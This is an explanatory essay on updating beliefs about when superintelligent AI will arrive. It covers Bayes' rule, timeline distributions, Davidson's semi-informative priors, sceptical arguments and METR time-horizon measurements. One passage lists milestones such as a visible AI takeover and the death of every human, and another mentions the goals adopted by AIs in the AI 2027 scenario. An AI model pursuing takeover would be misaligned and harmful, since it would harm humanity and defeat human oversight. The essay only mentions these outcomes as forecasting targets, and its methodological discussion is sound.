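# How to update beliefs about the arrival of superintelligent AI in light of evidence

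## What a forecast of superintelligence states

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. For decades researchers have tried to forecast when it, or the human-level AI that would come before it, might arrive. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a short history of these forecasts. In 1988 Hans Moravec expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, but in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil
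 gave a date of 2029 in his 1999 forecast and hasn't changed it since.

Recent forecasts lie just as far apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023. Their combined answers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Part of the gap comes from disagreement, and part from three years of fast progress. But the two groups were also forecasting different machines under different assumptions, and new results can't settle differences that arise from answering different questions.

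### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. A person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A person's credence before taking a piece of evidence into account is the prior, and their credence afterwards is the posterior.

Bayes' rule connects the two. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.25 is odds of 1 to 3. The rule is:

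posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives an example from American death records. About 275 million Americans were alive on January 1, 2000, and 2.4 million of them died that year, so the prior probability that a randomly chosen American died in 2000 is 0.9%, or odds of about 1 to 114. If we learn that the person was at least 75, we multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio. Of those who died, 57% were at least 75, compared with 5.6% of those who lived, so the ratio is 57 divided by 5.6, or about 10. The odds rise to about 1 to 11, a probability of 8.2%.

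Evidence that fits one hypothesis ten times better than its rival can still leave that hypothesis improbable, if it started low enough. We need both the 57% and the 5.6% to know how far to update. A result that would probably have turned up under either hypothesis has a likelihood ratio near 1 and should change beliefs very little, however impressive it is.

People with different priors can agree on a likelihood ratio and still reach different probabilities. A ratio of 3 takes one person from 10% to 25% and another from 50% to 75%. In medicine, the ratio often comes from a test's measured error rates. Forecasters can't measure it that way for superintelligence, because they don have a set of past cases in which it was three years away and others in which it was not. The ratio is therefore a judgment, and people argue about it.

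### A timeline is a distribution over dates

A person's timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some defined level. The probabilities for each coming year, plus any probability that it never happens, add up to 100%. A single year is a poor substitute for the full distribution. The table shows forecasts of the same milestone by two invented forecasters, both writing in December 2026.

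| Credence that it has arrived | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| by the end of 2027 | 8% | 1% |
| by the end of 2028 | 20% | 3% |
| by the end of 2029 | 30% | 5% |
| by the end of 2034 | 50% | 50% |
| by the end of 2044 | 65% | 90% |
| after 2100 or never | 15% | 1% |
| Most likely single year | 2028 | 2034 |

A and B both give the end of 2034 as their median, the date by which they think superintelligence is as likely as not to have arrived. But A thinks arrival within three years is six times as likely as B does and, unlike B, takes seriously the possibility that it won't arrive this century. Someone deciding what to have ready by 2029 would learn almost nothing from the forecasters' shared median.

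Real timelines tend to have a long tail, like A's. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave the full automation of coding a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The gap between his 50% and 90% dates is about 53 years, roughly ten times the five years between his 10% and 50% dates.

The mode is the single most likely year, and when a forecast has a long tail of later dates, it falls well before the median. A's mode is 2028, but A gives that year only a 12% chance and thinks it 80% likely that superintelligence will not have arrived by the end of 2028. Confusing the mode with the median distorted press coverage of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of AI overtaking humans. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were later. AI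 Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median at publication as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. Newspapers including the Guardian and the Independent then compared the old mode with the output of a newer model run on median settings, which made the forecasters' change of mind look larger than it was. Even that output is not quite a median, because running a model once with every setting at its median can give a noticeably different date from the median of many runs.

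A scenario is a different kind of claim because it combines many events. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the authors had picked what seemed most likely on the large questions and then filled in details that were each improbable. They gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs adopt in the story. Even a story made of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. If it needs five events, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, it has a 17% chance of coming true. An error in some detail is therefore weak evidence about the date, and a reader has to ask which part failed.

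### The milestones people forecast

A "timeline" can refer to the time until any of several events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, distinguishes the development of an AI with given abilities, its effects in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. He also lists AI taking over AI research, a visible takeover by AI, and the death of every human. Most published forecasts concern abilities, and a few milestones recur across them.

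| Milestone | What it takes |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the best human team working without AI |
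| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks |
| Transformative AI | AI has at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution |

HLMI is the milestone in the survey by Grace and colleagues, who told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. A machine that could replace every surgeon counts even if no hospital buys it. The even-odds date was 2047 when respondents were asked about "tasks" and 2116 when they were asked about "occupations". The wording for the Automated Coder comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Transformative AI is the milestone in a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

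"Virtually all" and "greatly exceeds" need a measure, and the AI Futures Project defines one for its own model. To count as TED-AI, a system placed in the present day, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, would have to be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. To count as superintelligence, its lead over the best humans must be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. These are thought experiments, but they give people who disagree about a forecast a specific claim to discuss.

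Reaching one milestone does not necessarily bring the next. HLMI covers every task, apparently including physical ones, whereas TED-AI covers only cognitive work, so an AI could pass the test for TED-AI while no robot can wire a house. To get from an Automated Coder to a SAR, an AI must gain what forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. Forecasters disagree about what follows a SAR. Mowshowitz expects it to lead quickly to TED-AI or superintelligence, because it can build its successors. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the step from SAR to superintelligence sometimes takes months, but sometimes progress stops accelerating until more computing power arrives. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 60% chance of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder, so even proof that coding was fully automated would leave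 a 40% chance of a longer wait.

Economic effects are tied even more loosely to the abilities in the table. The same group notes that the revenue of the leading AI companies, about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing roughly fourfold a year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031 if the trend held. The group gives that extrapolation some weight but does not know what level of revenue would mark general human-level ability. A company can earn a great deal from AI that has none of the abilities in the table, and a laboratory can develop one of them months before any customer pays for it.

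Evidence about one milestone may therefore be of little use in forecasting another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who made predictions at the start of 2025. Their median forecasts for test scores were mostly close. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. Their median revenue forecast was far too low, at $16 billion a year for three leading companies combined, compared with an actual figure of $30.4 billion. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted test scores about as accurately as those who expected it later.

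People expect a late date for different reasons, which helps explain the last finding. Some expect slow progress on tests, while others, such as the economist Ege Erdil, think high test scores are a poor guide to doing real work. Someone with the second view can predict the same score for next year as someone who expects HLMI by 2030, so the actual score gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 between their views. The ratio is not exactly 1 across all the forecasters, because those with early dates predicted somewhat higher scores on average. Evidence from messy work inside real organisations would separate the two views better.

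The same problem arises with forecasts about mathematics. Grace's respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050, and of wiring a new house by 2040. If AI solves such a mathematical problem decades early, they could conclude either that every milestone is nearer than they thought, or that they had the order wrong and should keep their forecast for wiring a house.

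### Conditions, and room for "never"

Many forecasts apply only under a stated condition. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If the condition fails, a missed date counts neither for nor against the forecaster.

An overall credence also has to include the case where a slowdown happens. Suppose someone gives a SAR in 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. Their overall credence is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. Two people who agree about the technology can still have different overall credences because they disagree about politics.

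The condition also needs a threshold for "substantial." *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has put off training its next frontier model by six weeks, to January 2027. Anthropic also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve later ones. Forecasters need to decide whether either delay would count as "substantial" before the year is out, while nobody knows which answer would suit them.

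A forecast of how fast AI will advance "if" nobody slows it down can also be read in two ways. Companies and governments are more likely to slow AI development when it is advancing alarmingly fast, so a year in which they don't is some evidence that progress was slower. A person who strictly conditions on no slowdown should therefore lower their estimate slightly. Most forecasters instead seem to mean how fast AI would advance if everyone left it alone.

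Some forecasts leave some probability for superintelligence arriving far in the future or never. In December 2025, Kokotajlo, whom the press treats as an advocate of early dates, still gave a 6% chance that there would be no general human-level AI even in 2050. Other methods rule out "never" without any argument for doing so. Grace and colleagues fitted each respondent's answers with a gamma distribution, in which the probability of arrival always rises to 100% over time. A respondent who thought machines would never do every task could shift the curve later but could not stop it from reaching 100%. Someone who puts 55% on "never" has no median arrival date.

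That share also grows as time passes. If superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2034 and there is no other news, Forecaster A removes the probability assigned to the years that have passed and scales up the remaining probabilities so they sum to 100%. The 15% for "after 2100 or never" becomes 30%. Philosophers call this step conditionalization, and it follows from Bayes' rule.

### A forecast that evidence can bear on

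Anthropic's prediction of very powerful AI by early 2027 shows how a forecast can be unclear about its probability and hard to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that some of the company's statements sound like a probability above one half, while others leave it unclear. If the strongest systems stay inside the company, it might also take time for public evidence to show whether the prediction came true. A forecast of a SAR is also hard to check from public evidence, because it depends on what a company "would rather" do with its researchers, which is a private preference.

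Five questions expose most such gaps:

- Which milestone is it, and what test decides a borderline case?
- By what date? "Soon" and "this decade" allow too much room for argument afterwards.
- With what probability? One date and one number are a minimum; three dates begin to show the shape of the distribution.
- Under what conditions, and what happens to the forecast if they fail?
- Who will settle it, from what evidence, and how long after the date?

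A forecast of a SAR that answers all five could give a 40% chance that, by December 31, 2028, an outside evaluator with staff inside a leading AI company will report that the company's AI systems, working without human researchers, make faster research progress than its human researchers would without AI. The forecast would be void if a government or the company halted frontier training for more than three months. It would be settled on reports published by June 2029.

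## Choosing a starting probability

A forecast with a clear milestone and date still needs a starting probability, or prior. The usual way to choose one is to take the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out. The inside view, which means forecasting from the mechanisms of the case itself, is then used as evidence to update the prior.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) formalizes the outside view. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that began AI research as a field. Once a year this person learns how many people are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), but nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human,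 at no greater cost. Superintelligence requires more, so the prior probability that it arrives by any given date should be lower.

Ignoring news about AI's abilities when choosing a prior prevents the common mistake of counting evidence twice. For example, someone might pick a high prior because chatbots impressed them, and then raise it for the same reason.

### Seventy failed trials

Davidson treats each year as a trial at building AGI, with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, the classic rule for such cases, gives the next trial a 1/(n+2) chance of success after n failures and no successes. In 2020, after 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But in 1956, at the time of the Dartmouth workshop, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting each month as a trial instead of each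 year would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%.

Davidson's remedy is to replace Laplace's opening 1/2 with a first-trial probability of 1/k, where k reflects how long ambitious research usually takes. After n failures, the next trial has a chance of 1/(k+n). The probability of failing m more times in a row is then

(k+n−1)/(k+n) × (k+n)/(k+n+1) × … × (k+n+m−2)/(k+n+m−1)

Almost everything cancels, leaving (k+n−1)/(k+n+m−1). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is therefore

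m/(k+n+m−1)

Davidson's central value for k is 300. By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failed yearly trials, so the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%. In 2020, after 64 failures, the chance of AGI by the same end date, 2036, was 16/379, or about 4.2%. The chance has fallen because six of those sixteen years have passed without AGI.

| First-trial probability | Years of research for an even chance of AGI | Chance by the end of 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
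|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 49 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 2,999 | 0.3% |

Seventy years of failure have surprisingly little effect on the numbers in this table. With k at 300, they lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370, and with k at 1000 they barely change it. Anyone whose answer is well under 1% gets it from a prior belief that AGI would take many centuries, because the record of failure cannot justify such a low number on its own.

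So the value of k matters most, and Davidson takes it from four reference classes, or groups of similar past cases.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
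| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Davidson finds the ambitious technologies most informative. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, but the list omits fields that failed, and he uses the cautious 1/300 partly to correct for that. The mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

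A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post of *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should then apply to mind reading or to extending the human lifespan indefinitely. That is a fair test, and Davidson's 1/100 ceiling in the table is meant to meet it. He supposes that scientists were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020. A generous prior for each would imply many such inventions every decade, but he expects fewer than 0.5 in ten years.

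Another objection is that there was no clear "first trial" at building AGI. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of an explainer called the method it describes useless for this reason. The length of a trial is arbitrary, but the forecast need not depend on it. If we set the chance of success in the first 20 years at 10%, switching from yearly to monthly trials gives twelve times as many trials, each with a much smaller chance of success, and the forecast stays about the same. Choosing the 10% is a harder problem because nobody can measure it.

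### Counting researchers and computing power

Yearly trials give 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. Davidson therefore tries a second definition of a trial, in which each 1% rise in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI counts as one. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014, gets the same forecast as it would with yearly trials. His preferred estimate of the AI field's growth is about 11% a year.

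At 11% growth, a calendar year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as it would in an ordinary field. The 70 years since 1956 count as about 174 ordinary years, and the next ten count as about 25 if the growth continues. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 becomes 25/(300+174+25−1), or 5.0%, nearly double the figure from calendar years. Faster growth adds both past failures and future trials, but the failures have less effect because they are added to the 300 already in the denominator.

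The probability rises further if a trial is defined as a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson estimated that this amount grew by nearly 18 powers of ten, from a dollar's worth of computing in 1956 to what was used to train the language model GPT-3 in 2020. He expected it to grow by another three to six powers of ten by 2036.

The result also depends on when we start counting failures. In one version, Davidson assumes that AGI needs at least as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks, roughly 10²¹ operations. On that assumption, every smaller system was bound to fail, so those failures are not evidence about larger ones.

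In 2021 Davidson's central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting researcher-years and 15% counting computing power. He combined them, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the combined forecast reaches a 10% probability of AGI around 2044 and 50% only after 2100. Davidson also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI, as it did.

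A forecaster who now gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2036 therefore needs a reason that this method doesn't supply. Davidson left out how close AI systems are to AGI and how quickly they are improving, and he acknowledged that some people consider this the most important evidence.

### What makes a claim extraordinary

Many people would put the prior far below 2.6%. One reason is what Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls default scepticism. He considers together the predictions that AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, that systems far beyond the best humans will quickly follow, and that these systems will transform the world very soon after that. If all three are right, the largest and fastest transformation in human history will happen within a few years. Williams writes that crazy things rarely happen and that extraordinary claims require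 extraordinary evidence.

The more confident a person is that superintelligence would quickly cause the transformation, the more this lowers their prior for superintelligence. The probability of the transformation must be at least the probability of superintelligence multiplied by the chance that superintelligence would cause it. Suppose someone gives a transformation on that scale a 1% chance in the next ten years. If they are 90% sure that superintelligence arriving in those years would cause one before the decade ends, they can give its arrival a probability of at most about 1.1%. If they put that chance at only 20%, because hospitals, courts and building sites change slowly, they can go as high as 5%.

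Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, doesn't think they have a conclusive argument. He thinks their best points show at most that the believers are wrong about speed and scale.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a more detailed case. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad begins with the principle about extraordinary claims, and in a footnote he defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability. On that definition the principle follows from Bayes' rule, and no one should dispute it. But it can't show that this particular claim has a low prior. His other four reasons have to do that:

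- Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the whole runs only ten times faster.
- Growth runs into physical limits. Chips overheat, factories cost billions, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
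- Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and similar tasks.

These reasons are not equally strong. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept improving at a steady pace because companies added more people and money. AI systems that do research could provide the next increase in effort. Thorstad replies that the problems are hard no matter who works on them. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether effort will grow faster than difficulty.

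The point about chess depends on the choice of scale. Under the standard rating system, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad asked his opponents for a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. The time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, is now a candidate. Williams cites a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and three to four months since 2024. But this is evidence about AI's progress, so it should enter through a likelihood ratio rather than the prior.

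Thorstad is also attacking a stronger claim than the arrival of superintelligence. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts growth like that in a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. AI could greatly exceed the best humans after ten years of steady improvement, without an intelligence explosion. A reader who accepts all of Thorstad's reasons should give less probability to a sudden jump, but still needs a prior for the slower routes.

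### Which past to count

Whether a claim is extraordinary depends on the cases we compare it with. In January 2026 a commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* argued that superintelligence is unlikely in the near future because any single decade, out of all possible decades, has a very small chance of being the one when it arrives. That chance depends on how many decades count as possible. It is 1% with a hundred decades and 0.01% with ten thousand, and the argument includes no basis for choosing between them. It also assigns the same probability to a decade in which thousands of people are working on the problem as to a decade in the Bronze Age.

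Davidson shows how much that last assumption matters. If we start counting failures in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, there are about 7,000 failed trials, and the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, drops from 4.2% to 0.22%. But technology hardly changed during most of those years. When Davidson weights each year by the growth of the world economy, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts for only 220 trials, and the chance rises to 2.7%.

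Allowing for past acceleration raises the probability about twelvefold. A person who isn't sure which way of counting is right should average the two probabilities, weighting each by their confidence in it. Equal weights give about 1.5%, most of which comes from the larger probability. The average falls to 0.3% only if the person is about 97% confident that ancient years deserve as much weight as modern ones.

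Past acceleration also weakens the intuition that the fastest change in history can't happen soon. The Industrial Revolution, too, was extraordinary compared with the five thousand years before it.

But acceleration can stop. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued hyperbolic growth would make the population infinite by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

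Population growth slowed mainly because people had smaller families. No similar change limits how many copies of an AI researcher a company can run, though chips and electricity do. Some cases of fast growth in history kept accelerating for centuries and others levelled off within decades, so history supports neither a prior near zero nor a confident extrapolation.

### The missing instructions

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, thinks there is no rational basis for concern because the prediction that AI will be smarter than us by 2030 is "purely speculative." In a video quoted in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026), she argues that the prediction depends on machines that can build machines smarter than themselves, but nobody can say exactly which operations those machines would have to carry out. If people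 knew, she says, they would have built such machines already.

Häggström, a researcher at the same institute, objects that the argument would apply to every technology that doesn't yet exist, because its only premise about smarter-than-human AI is that nobody yet knows how to build it. By the same reasoning, economists would have no rational basis for forecasting growth, because most of the growth they forecast comes from technology that no one has invented.

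Häggström's test case is nuclear energy. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn him about nuclear weapons, which did not yet exist. Häggström argues that by Hattiangadi's reasoning, Rutherford was justified and the letter to Roosevelt had no rational basis.

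The first atomic bomb exploded less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech, so a technology is not necessarily far away just because nobody can say how to build it. But this is a single case, and we remember it because the sceptic was wrong. To learn how often such dismissals are right, we would need a list of all the ideas that leading scientists have dismissed, including those that came to nothing.

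The evidence available at the two dates also differed, which helps Hattiangadi's case. In September 1933 even Szilard did not know of an element that would sustain a chain reaction. By August 1939 physicists had discovered that uranium nuclei split and release neutrons. This gave a much better basis for concern, so a sensible person's credence, which should have been low but above zero in 1933, would have risen a long way by 1939.

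Missing instructions are therefore evidence against a technology arriving soon. If 60% of the technologies that arrive within a given ten years lack a known design at the start, compared with 99% of those that don't arrive, the likelihood ratio is about 0.6, which would lower a credence of 2.6% to 1.6%. That reduction may be too large, because the projects in Davidson's reference classes also began without a design, so his prior already partly accounts for the missing instructions.

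Machine learning weakens the premise further. Engineers built programs that beat the world's best Go players by specifying a training process that produced the skill, without being able to list the operations that produce a winning move. Builders of smarter-than-human AI might likewise succeed without the exact knowledge that Hattiangadi asks for, though Go doesn't show that they will.

Häggström notes that her conclusion could mean either that the probability is negligible or that we should ignore the possibility whatever its probability. A lack of instructions doesn't show that the probability is negligible. Whether to ignore the possibility regardless is a question about how to act on small probabilities, which no prior can settle.

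### How fast evidence overcomes a low prior

Extraordinary evidence is more common than it sounds. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number of a lottery with ten million tickets. Before we read the paper, that number had a one in ten million chance of winning. If the paper makes a mistake once in a thousand draws, and a mistake is equally likely to produce any of the other numbers, it would print this number by mistake only about once in ten billion draws. The likelihood ratio is therefore about ten billion, so an ordinary newspaper report raises the probability that this number won from one in ten million to about 99.9%.

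No single result about AI is that decisive, but moderate results add up. A person who starts at 1% needs five results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, to pass 50%, provided each ratio takes the earlier results into account. The table shows how different combined likelihood ratios change four priors. The 1% and 18% priors are the ends of Davidson's published range.

| Prior | After a combined ratio of 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
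|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 69% | 96% | 99.5% |
| 2.6% | 21% | 73% | 96% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Two people who agree on every likelihood ratio can move apart before they come together. If they start at 18% and 1%, they are 17 percentage points apart. The gap grows to about 60 points after evidence with a combined ratio of 10, and shrinks to less than 9 points when the combined ratio reaches 1,000. A widening gap therefore doesn't prove that either person is reasoning badly. But no amount of evidence can change a prior of exactly zero.

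Davidson illustrates convergence with a traveller in an unfamiliar country who sees ten dry days in a row. If the traveller initially thought the chance of rain each day was 1/2, the estimate falls to 1/12. If the initial estimate was 1/50, it falls only to 1/60. The two estimates differed by a factor of 25 at the start and now differ by a factor of 5. After a thousand dry days they would be 1/1002 and 1/1050, so the starting point would hardly matter.

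For AGI, the failures so far are too few to have this effect. Someone who in 1956 gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000 would by 2020 have shifted only to 39% on 1/100 and 61% on 1/1000. Even people who start from the same probability can end up with different estimates if some were more confident in it than others. In Davidson's method, a hundred failures can lower an initial 1/100 to 1/200, or only to 1/110 if the person was surer about how difficult the task was.

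Convergence also requires agreement about what the evidence means. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Enough strong evidence would bring them together if they differed only in their priors, but if they also disagree about the likelihood ratios, more data can leave them as far apart as before. To find out whether they do, each person can write down, before the next result arrives, how probable that result would be if superintelligence were close and if it were not.

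## Deciding how much a new result should move a forecast

Most of the work of updating comes before the result does. A forecaster should:

1. name the rival hypotheses, each with a milestone and a date;
2. write down how probable the result is under each one, before knowing how it turned out;
3. work out the likelihood ratio;
4. multiply the prior odds by that ratio.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive before 2029. A SAR is an AI that a company would rather rely on than its best human research team. An AI company is about to test whether its latest model can finish a month-long research project alone. The forecaster gives the model a 60% chance of success if a SAR is coming before 2029, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The model succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 20%, or 3, so the forecaster multiplies the odds of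 a SAR before 2029 by 3. They rise from 3:7 to 9:7, which is a probability of about 56%.

The 0.2 is harder to estimate, because "not before 2029" covers both a SAR in 2030 and no SAR ever, and the forecaster has to average over these possibilities. Suppose 40% of the remaining probability is on a SAR arriving from 2029 to 2035, which would give the model a 0.35 chance of success, and 60% is on later dates or never, which would give it a 0.1 chance. The weighted average is 0.2. A forecaster who considers only the second group will use 0.1 and update too far.

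Writing the numbers down before seeing the result guards against hindsight bias. A person who already knows that the model succeeded can easily believe that they expected it all along, which pushes the ratio towards 1, or that only their favourite hypothesis explains it, which pushes the ratio far above 1.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A week later, a research group publishes its own analysis of the same test and also concludes that the model succeeded. If the forecaster multiplies by 3 again, the odds become 27 to 7, which is a credence of 79%.

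That is a mistake, because most of the second report was predictable from the first. The forecaster needs the probability of the second report under each hypothesis, given the first report. Once the company has announced a success, a favourable analysis of the same data might have a 0.9 chance if a SAR is near and a 0.75 chance if it isn't. The analysts could have found an error, so their report is still some evidence, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. The credence rises from 56% to 61%. Counting the same evidence twice would add another 18 percentage points.

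It is easy to count the same evidence about AI more than once, because a few models produce most of the results. When a company releases a strong model, people soon read the company's announcement, an evaluator's score, a newspaper story and a forecaster's revised dates. Four independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a probability of 30% to 97%, but these four items may all come from one set of tests.

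Overlap between new evidence and old is least obvious when the new evidence is other people's opinions. When Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their timelines in April 2026, one of their reasons was that AI company researchers they respected kept predicting the automation of AI research soon. Those researchers had seen many of the same models as Kokotajlo and colleagues, but they may also have seen unreleased ones. Their opinion therefore had some independent value, and Kokotajlo and colleagues gave it a little weight.

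### METR's time horizons

Forecasters rely heavily on time horizons. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider them the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the measure in March 2025.

METR first times skilled people on a large set of tasks, most in software. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid these people extra for speed or success and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. AI models then attempt the same tasks. They succeed less often on longer ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the success rate is 50%. This length was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, a doubling about every seven months.

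The trend has since steepened. METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.), gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which means the horizon grows tenfold in a year. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, had already estimated tenfold growth. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of the computing budget, but no slowdown had appeared by November.

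The growth rate of the time horizon is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the version of METR's test released in January 2026, had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Measuring more would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars.

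*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

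Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the older part of the trend a poor guide to the future. The recent part is less affected, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

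A larger doubt is whether success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models in September, Naam compares an inferred horizon of nearly 27 hours with about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

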